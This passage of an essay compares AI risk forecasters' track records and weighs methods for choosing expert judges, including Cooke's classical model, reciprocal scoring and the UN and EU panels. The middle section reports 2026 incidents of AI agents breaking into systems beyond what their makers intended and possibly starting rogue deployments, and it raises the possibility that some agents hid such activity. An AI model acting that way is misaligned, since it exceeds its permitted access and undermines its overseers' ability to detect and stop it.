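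Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, and the result depends on their method. They averaged within categories first, which gave about 65%, while a plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75%. They also had to choose between two versions of one forecast, because the original graph of METR's time horizon contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the original graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected one. They published their data, so critics can repeat the calculation with other choices.

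The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. In early 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. Part of the confusion is that 2027 was the scenario's single most likely date, not the date by which the forecasters thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's median for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones was then late 2029. In April he moved it up to mid-2028, partly because new models were handling longer programming tasks (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

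In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates again. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI contributing this much was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Some of the people most worried about AI had therefore underestimated it too. But METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times, so the new date depends on an uncertain measurement.

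Forecasters are right to revise their forecasts when they see new evidence. But when their dates move from 2029 to 2027 within a year, readers should treat any one date as accurate to within a few years at best.

### Failed predictions on both sides

Sceptics have repeatedly described things as beyond AI that it then did, as Pinker did from 2019 onwards. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great advances in mathematics, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI researchers' forecasts were little better. In Grace's survey of December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. This happened less than two years after the survey, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

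Smaller claims also proved wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten things that its author had thought AI was unlikely to do that year. One was to play a Pokémon game, without special help, as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

Concerned judges have also made predictions that failed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a post from June 2026, grades the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected superintelligence within about a decade. He predicted that open models would fall far behind and leave America with a lasting lead. The post marks this wrong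 because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind.

Counting such errors is an unfair way to compare the two sides. Sceptics collect visible mistakes faster, because a claim that AI will never do something is proved wrong as soon as AI does it, while a prediction that AI will one day kill everyone can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline. The count can also favour sceptics. Anyone who predicts every January that AI won't cause a catastrophe that year has been right every time so far, and would still have a perfect record just before a disaster.

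Forecasts with a date and a clear outcome are more useful, and one is nearly due. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood works on AI safety, so both sides of the disagreement take the danger seriously.

### From speed to danger

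In the four-step version of the risk argument, people build AI able to overpower humanity, its goals conflict with ours, nobody stops it, and humanity never recovers. The forecasts that have come due bear almost entirely on the first step. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI improves might still be wrong about the later steps, just as someone in 1930 who foresaw that airliners would cross the Atlantic in a few hours might still have badly misjudged how often they would crash.

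They do make that step more likely than many unconcerned judges thought. Some of the AI experts in Field's survey, and many superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, gave low estimates partly because they expected advanced AI to be far away. Those people have a reason to raise their estimates, but people who think even a superintelligence would be safe do not.

LEAP's ninth wave gives an idea of how much speed should matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, given either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. For the period to 2100, the median expert said 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, with slow progress as the only alternative. Her overall risk is

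20% × 10% + 80% × 2% = 3.6%.

If she concludes from the last 18 months that rapid progress is 80% likely, her estimate of the risk rises to 8.4%. That is a large change, but evidence about speed cannot raise her estimate above 10% unless she changes her mind about what happens once powerful AI exists.

Even the fivefold difference may not be due to speed alone. Alexander points out that forecasting what will happen if a condition holds differs from forecasting what that condition will cause. For example, rapid progress might be more common in futures where governments regulate little, and some of the extra danger would then come from the weak regulation.

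No resolved forecast tests whether a powerful AI's goals would conflict with ours, but the incidents of 2026 are relevant. AI agents broke into real computer systems that their makers had not meant them to enter, so we can no longer reasonably say that AI only does what people intend. The break-ins don't show that the agents wanted power, since an agent may break into a system because that is the quickest way to finish its task and a badly built test allowed it. LeCun explains the summer's incidents in roughly this way. METR's finding that some agents plausibly had a motive to start a rogue deployment is harder to explain that way.

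One open question from the 2023 adversarial collaboration does concern this kind of behaviour. It is whether, by 2030, a developer will try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power. The concerned group thought this six times as likely as the unconcerned group did. If it happens, it will be the first clear sign that concerned judges are better at foreseeing dangerous behaviour as well as rapid progress.

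It is less clear from the incidents whether people could stop a dangerous AI. Outsiders and developers noticed the break-ins, and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. In June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. An unconcerned judge can say that institutions respond once something goes wrong, and some LEAP forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a large one can happen. A concerned judge can answer that people caught only the agents that were bad at hiding. Neither the forecasts nor the incidents provide evidence about whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI.

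A real track record on forecasts of harm will take years to build. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters by that year. These forecasts are so close that the outcome could hardly show which group judges harm better.

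## How to choose judges without assuming the answer

Events will take years to show which group judges AI's dangers best, but governments are already appointing experts to advise them. An organiser who doesn't want to choose experts for their opinions can rate them on something else, such as how well they know the limits of their own knowledge. Several methods do this, but in each, the organiser makes at least one choice that can favour one side before anybody has answered a question.

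### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke published his "classical model" for combining expert judgments in 1991. Scientists have since used it where data is scarce, for example to estimate volcanic hazards. The organiser mixes the questions she wants answered with test questions whose answers she knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low figure that he thinks has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a middle figure with a 50% chance and a high figure with a 95% chance. If he judges his own uncertainty correctly, then on 20 test questions about one true answer should fall below his low figure, nine between his low and middle figures, nine between his middle and high figures, and one above his high figure.

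The calibration score measures how well his results fit that pattern. The organiser calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and pₖ is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). A perfect fit gives T = 0. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, according to a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

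An expert who knows almost nothing can be well calibrated if he gives very wide ranges, so the organiser also calculates an information score. It compares his answer with one that spreads the probability evenly over all plausible values:

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the questions,

where rₖ is the share of the plausible values that each interval covers. Narrow ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to his calibration score times his information score, and is zero if his calibration falls below a cutoff.

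In the invented example below, three judges answer 20 test questions, and the cutoff is 0.05. For simplicity, each judge's range always covers the same share of the plausible values and sits in the middle of them.

| Judge | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Share of plausible values in the judge's range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.19 | 56% |
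| Ruth | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 44% |
| Omar | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.01 | 0% |

Omar's narrow ranges are the most informative, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside them, when only about two should have. He gets no weight because he is overconfident. Suppose Ines then puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, Ruth at 10% and Omar at 40%. The weighted average is 5.5%, while a simple average would be 17%. If Omar had said 0.1% instead, the simple average would be 4%, but the weighted average would still be 5.5%, because he has no weight whatever risk he gives.

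### Test questions that favour one side

Test questions should resemble the questions of interest. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a study that tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. There are no past human extinctions to ask about, so an organiser would have to use related subjects. Questions about the test scores that AI systems reached in 2026 would favour people who expected fast progress, many of whom are concerned about AI risk. Questions about earlier technological scares that came to nothing would favour people who are hard to alarm. Neither set mentions extinction, but the choice between them could largely decide which experts get the most weight.

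Similar test questions also distort the scores. The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, but a single surprise, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities, can push many answers in the same direction. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that this gives well-calibrated experts poor scores. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies with 18 to 21 test questions each, Calleo estimates that the questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

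In the example, if the 20 questions count as only 12 independent ones, the simplest correction multiplies T by 12/20. Omar's calibration score then rises from 0.006 to 0.058, just above the cutoff, and he gets 18% of the weight. The group's risk estimate rises from 5.5% to 12.4%, although no individual estimate has changed. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In Calleo's model, if the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions counts as at most about 15 independent ones.

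Supporters of the method have also made a circular argument. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and a colleague used his own scoring formula to compare his weights with simple averaging, and tested both on the same questions that had set the weights. That comparison was almost certain to favour his method. A fairer one would set the weights with half of the questions and measure accuracy on the other half. In the AI dispute, each side could propose half of the test questions, and both could approve the full set before anyone answered them.

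### Reciprocal scoring

Scoring experts on test questions gives them no reason to work hard on a question that nobody can settle in time to reward them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question well and answer honestly, her best guess about their answer is also her best guess about the truth.

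The method works only if forecasters expect one another to make an effort. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same figure. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win with any of these answers if all three give it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her answer.

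Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked within a few weeks. They asked 1,284 people to predict figures such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had its prizes awarded by lottery. The first two groups' median estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers scored the whole range of each prediction, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

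In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, they underestimated the size of the epidemic. The median forecast for 2021 with no change of policy was about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 that year by the end of September. A forecaster who had expected 317,000 deaths would have earned less by saying so, because the method pays people for matching the others' forecasts even when those are wrong.

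Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues answer that somebody else on a large team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That assumption is reasonable for a foreign newspaper article but not for a company's secret test results. If each person has a 0.1% chance of learning about an unreleased model, there is a 95% chance that the whole team will miss it. An employee who had seen the model would score better by ignoring what they saw.

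### Whose median counts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that those strongly concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

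This may have happened because concerned participants assumed that others were more like themselves and their friends than they really were. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An unconcerned reader could take the result as a sign that concerned people judge badly in general, but in a tournament full of AI risk specialists, the same habit would have hurt unconcerned participants.

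When participants are paid for matching a reference group's forecast, the choice of group can determine which answer earns the most, whatever they believe. To maximize their pay, participants matched against the superforecasters should have put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, that group's median, while those matched against the AI experts should have said 3%.

An organiser could avoid favouring one camp by asking everyone to predict each camp's median estimate. The scores would show who understands both sides, which is useful in a judge and doesn't depend on the judge's own estimate. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes more broadly that people be rewarded for predicting how others will rate questions and explanations as well as probabilities. None of these scores shows which camp is right about AI.

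### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published a related method in 2004 under the name Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

using an average that suits ratios (the geometric mean). People earn a further amount for predicting the shares accurately. An answer does well if it is more common than people expected, even if few people give it.

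This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who likes a film tends to expect it to have more fans than someone who doesn't. She should therefore expect the average respondent to underestimate the number of fans, so "I liked it" is the answer most likely to earn her money. Prelec proved that honest answers are the best strategy when everyone else is honest, provided there are many respondents and they start from the same background beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite later work in which the method made online survey answers more honest.

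Prelec and others later used the same idea to look for correct answers as well as honest ones. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the answers against a predicted 25%, so it is surprisingly popular. It is also correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect many others to get it wrong, while people who think the capital is Philadelphia see no reason for anyone to disagree.

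In the AI dispute, both camps think they can explain the other's mistake, so neither has this advantage. The result would also depend on news coverage. About half of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. If researchers had expected only 30% of their colleagues to say so, that answer would have scored ln(50/30) = 0.51, and a lower estimate ln(50/70) = −0.34. If alarming headlines had led them to expect 70%, the scores would have been reversed, and the surprisingly popular answer would have changed from "at least 10%" to "less than 10%", even though the danger and researchers' opinions of it had stayed the same.

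This method, too, cannot detect a mistake that everybody shares. If all the respondents give the same wrong answer and expect everyone else to give it, that answer scores ln(100/100) = 0, the same as a right answer that everyone gives.

### The United Nations panel

The organisers of official expert panels seldom use any of these scores. They usually select members by credentials, nationality and interests. A recent example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN General Assembly (2025) created to assess existing research on non-military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

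More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technology reviewed the candidates before the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. In a UN transcript of an earlier press conference, he lists the kinds of expertise he had looked for, from machine learning and cybersecurity to public health and childhood development.

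Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counts 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries on the panel. Their places of residence are less balanced, since nine live in the United States and only three of the eight from Africa still live in Africa. Most members are computer scientists or engineers, while philosophy, psychology, law and medicine have one member each. The panel is therefore much better equipped to judge what AI systems can do than how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

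Guterres described the members as independent of any government, company or institution. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they speak for themselves, but they can keep their jobs. Minkara, a UN information page, mentions the private sector and governments among their backgrounds. Some states had doubts. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

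The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report before a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report listed the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omitted how much each gave and on what conditions. It also contained no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues call this a lack of transparency, not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

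Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report obscures disagreement, since it says only that "no member endorses every point". A reader can't tell whether one member or 19 objected to a given statement. Anonymous estimates from each of the 40 members would have been more informative, and no one would have had to defend an unpopular view in public.

### The European Union panel

The EU's AI Act is stricter about conflicts of interest. Members of its scientific panel must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The panel helps enforce the law and can warn the European Commission that a model may pose a risk across the EU.

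*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), urged the Commission to reject every candidate with a conflict of interest. It quoted David Michaels, a former US official for workplace safety, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter cited *The Grey Hoodie Project* on company money in universities, and warned that AI companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. ICCL thought the Commission would easily find enough good academics without conflicts. It suggested that if the Commission couldn't, experts with conflicts could join a separate advisory forum.

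The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, was more worried about expertise and openness. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) asked the Commission to name the technical fields the panel needed, such as AI model testing and cybersecurity, and to publish every member's declaration of interests, including relevant facts about close relatives, within two weeks. It also proposed that a simple majority of the panel could issue a warning, since a warning doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

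The institute wanted one to three experts from each member state and associated country that had a qualified applicant. This would leave 29 seats for the best remaining candidates, wherever they came from. National quotas don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but they can exclude a better expert from a country that already has three.

A professor with a grant from an AI company may fail the EU's rule, while one funded by donors alarmed about AI can pass. This makes sense for a body that helps to regulate AI companies. If the same panel had to judge the risk of extinction, the rule would need to cover both kinds of funding. The two would still be hard to separate because some donors, as Ahmed's report suggests, have also financed AI companies.

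### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about whether estimates of extinction risk are meaningful.

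Bengio is also co-chair of the UN panel, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The two bodies should therefore not count as fully independent sources when they agree. Their agreement would have been stronger evidence if they had different chairs, with no loss of expertise if equally good candidates were available.

### The MIT Delphi study

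*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

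The experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of them. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals. With practical and affordable precautions, these two figures fell to 12% and 9%, and only five risks stayed above 10%.

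"Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The 18 figures can't be added together because one disaster could count under several headings.

Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, and 269 of the 272 had the experience. The organisers found them through a database of experts, recommendations from other participants, professional networks, and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited through the database and recommendations, 163 completed the survey, which suggests that about 40% of the panel came through professional networks or the public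 form.

Each stage of this process could have favoured people who were concerned about AI. Someone who thinks AI's harms are minor is less likely to spend two years working on them or to fill in the form. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and according to the study, they may have been especially worried about those. Any such selection would be partial and its strength is unknown, so nobody can correct for it. The sponsor, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the data or the analysis, and a bank has no obvious reason to want a high or a low figure.

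Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons between rounds can correct misunderstandings. But once everyone has seen the group's answers, they may move towards the middle without learning anything, so agreement in the third round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first. The organisers could have added a few test questions to see whether the best-calibrated members answered differently from the rest.

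### Excluding people with interests

A panel that excludes everyone with a financial interest avoids the distortion that medical reviewers found in company-sponsored trials, and the public can easily understand the rule. The main drawback is that the panel loses the knowledge of employees at the leading companies, who have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't and know which safety measures engineers actually use. Only nine participants in the MIT study worked at such companies.

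Excluding insiders from a panel doesn't remove their influence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel warns in its report against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but bases its account of AI's abilities largely on evidence from developers and people close to them. A panel without insiders may depend even more on what companies publish, and have no member who knows what the companies left out.

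The Grey Hoodie Project found that many computer science professors have taken money from technology companies, so the rule may also exclude a large part of the field. A ban on current employees and shareholders would remove far fewer people than a ban on anyone who has ever had a company grant. ICCL's advisory forum could recover some of the lost knowledge. Insiders could give evidence and answer questions, as witnesses do in court, while others reached the verdict.

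### Balancing declared views

Another design lets people with conflicts of interest serve if they declare them, and gives each side a similar number of seats. This keeps insiders on the panel and ensures that somebody challenges weak arguments. The 2023 adversarial collaboration worked this way, and it was good at finding out why the two sides disagreed.

Giving opposing sides equal seats risks false balance. If 97% of climate researchers accept that people are causing global warming and the other 3% get half the seats, each dissenter is about 32 times as likely to be chosen as each member of the majority. A viewer who sees one scientist from each side will think the field is divided.

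With AI risk, it isn't clear where to draw the line between the two sides. About half of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. If an organiser draws the line at 10%, she can give each side half of the seats without over-representing anyone. If she draws it at 25% and still splits the seats equally, each researcher above the line is three times as likely to get a seat as each one below it. She has to decide what counts as a moderate view before the panel meets, and that decision affects what the panel will say.

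The UN scientific panel aims to evaluate evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", according to McNeil (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. That is a sound rule for reading evidence, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the right answer must lie in the middle.

A balanced panel's vote is also uninformative if members vote with their side, because the organiser fixed the result by choosing them. If ten concerned and ten unconcerned members vote ten to ten, the public learns only how many seats each side had. The panel's arguments may still be valuable, and any change of mind would be. But a member who represents one side has a reason not to change her mind, since that side may then want to replace her.

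### Drawing judges at random

The third design is to define a field before asking anyone's opinion and then choose people from it at random. Grace's survey comes close to this by inviting nearly everyone on a list of authors. A smaller panel could meet for several weeks, hear evidence from both sides and study the arguments, which few respondents to a 16-minute survey have done.

A random panel's opinions are evidence of what the field thinks, unlike a balanced panel's, but a small random panel can be unrepresentative by chance. If half the field is concerned, a random panel of 40 will usually have between 14 and 26 concerned members. The organiser can publish that margin of error, which she can't do for a hand-picked panel.

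Non-response bias can affect a random panel as well as a survey. If half of the field is concerned, and concerned people are twice as likely to agree to serve, two thirds of the panel will be concerned. Good pay and personal invitations could reduce this bias. If 80% of concerned people and 60% of the others accepted, the concerned share would fall to 57%. A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a fair panel, but it leaves less room for bias, and it is much easier to achieve with 40 people than with 20,000.

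The hardest choice is which fields to draw judges from. A list of machine learning authors leaves out most people who understand governments, and a list of people who work on AI risk is likely to contain too many who are worried about it. An organiser could choose ten people each from machine learning, computer security, political science and forecasting, and publish each group's estimates separately. Readers who thought one group irrelevant could then ignore it. The organiser would still have to defend the choice of fields, but both sides could examine the list before knowing what anyone on it would say.

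Governments may resist a lottery because they want a say in who advises them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that it loses authority if it neglects either. If a lottery happened to select no one from Africa or China, the panel would struggle to persuade governments there. Drawing separately from each region would prevent this, but scientists in regions with few experts would then have a better chance of selection than those elsewhere.

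An organiser could also combine the three designs. Randomly chosen judges without large financial interests could give the estimates, company insiders could testify after declaring their own interests, and each camp could choose advocates to question the witnesses. Both camps could agree on test questions beforehand, and the organiser could publish the results with and without Cooke's weights so that readers could see how much the weighting mattered. Such a panel would cost far more than a survey and take months, and some of the evidence might be out of date by the end if AI changed enough in that time.
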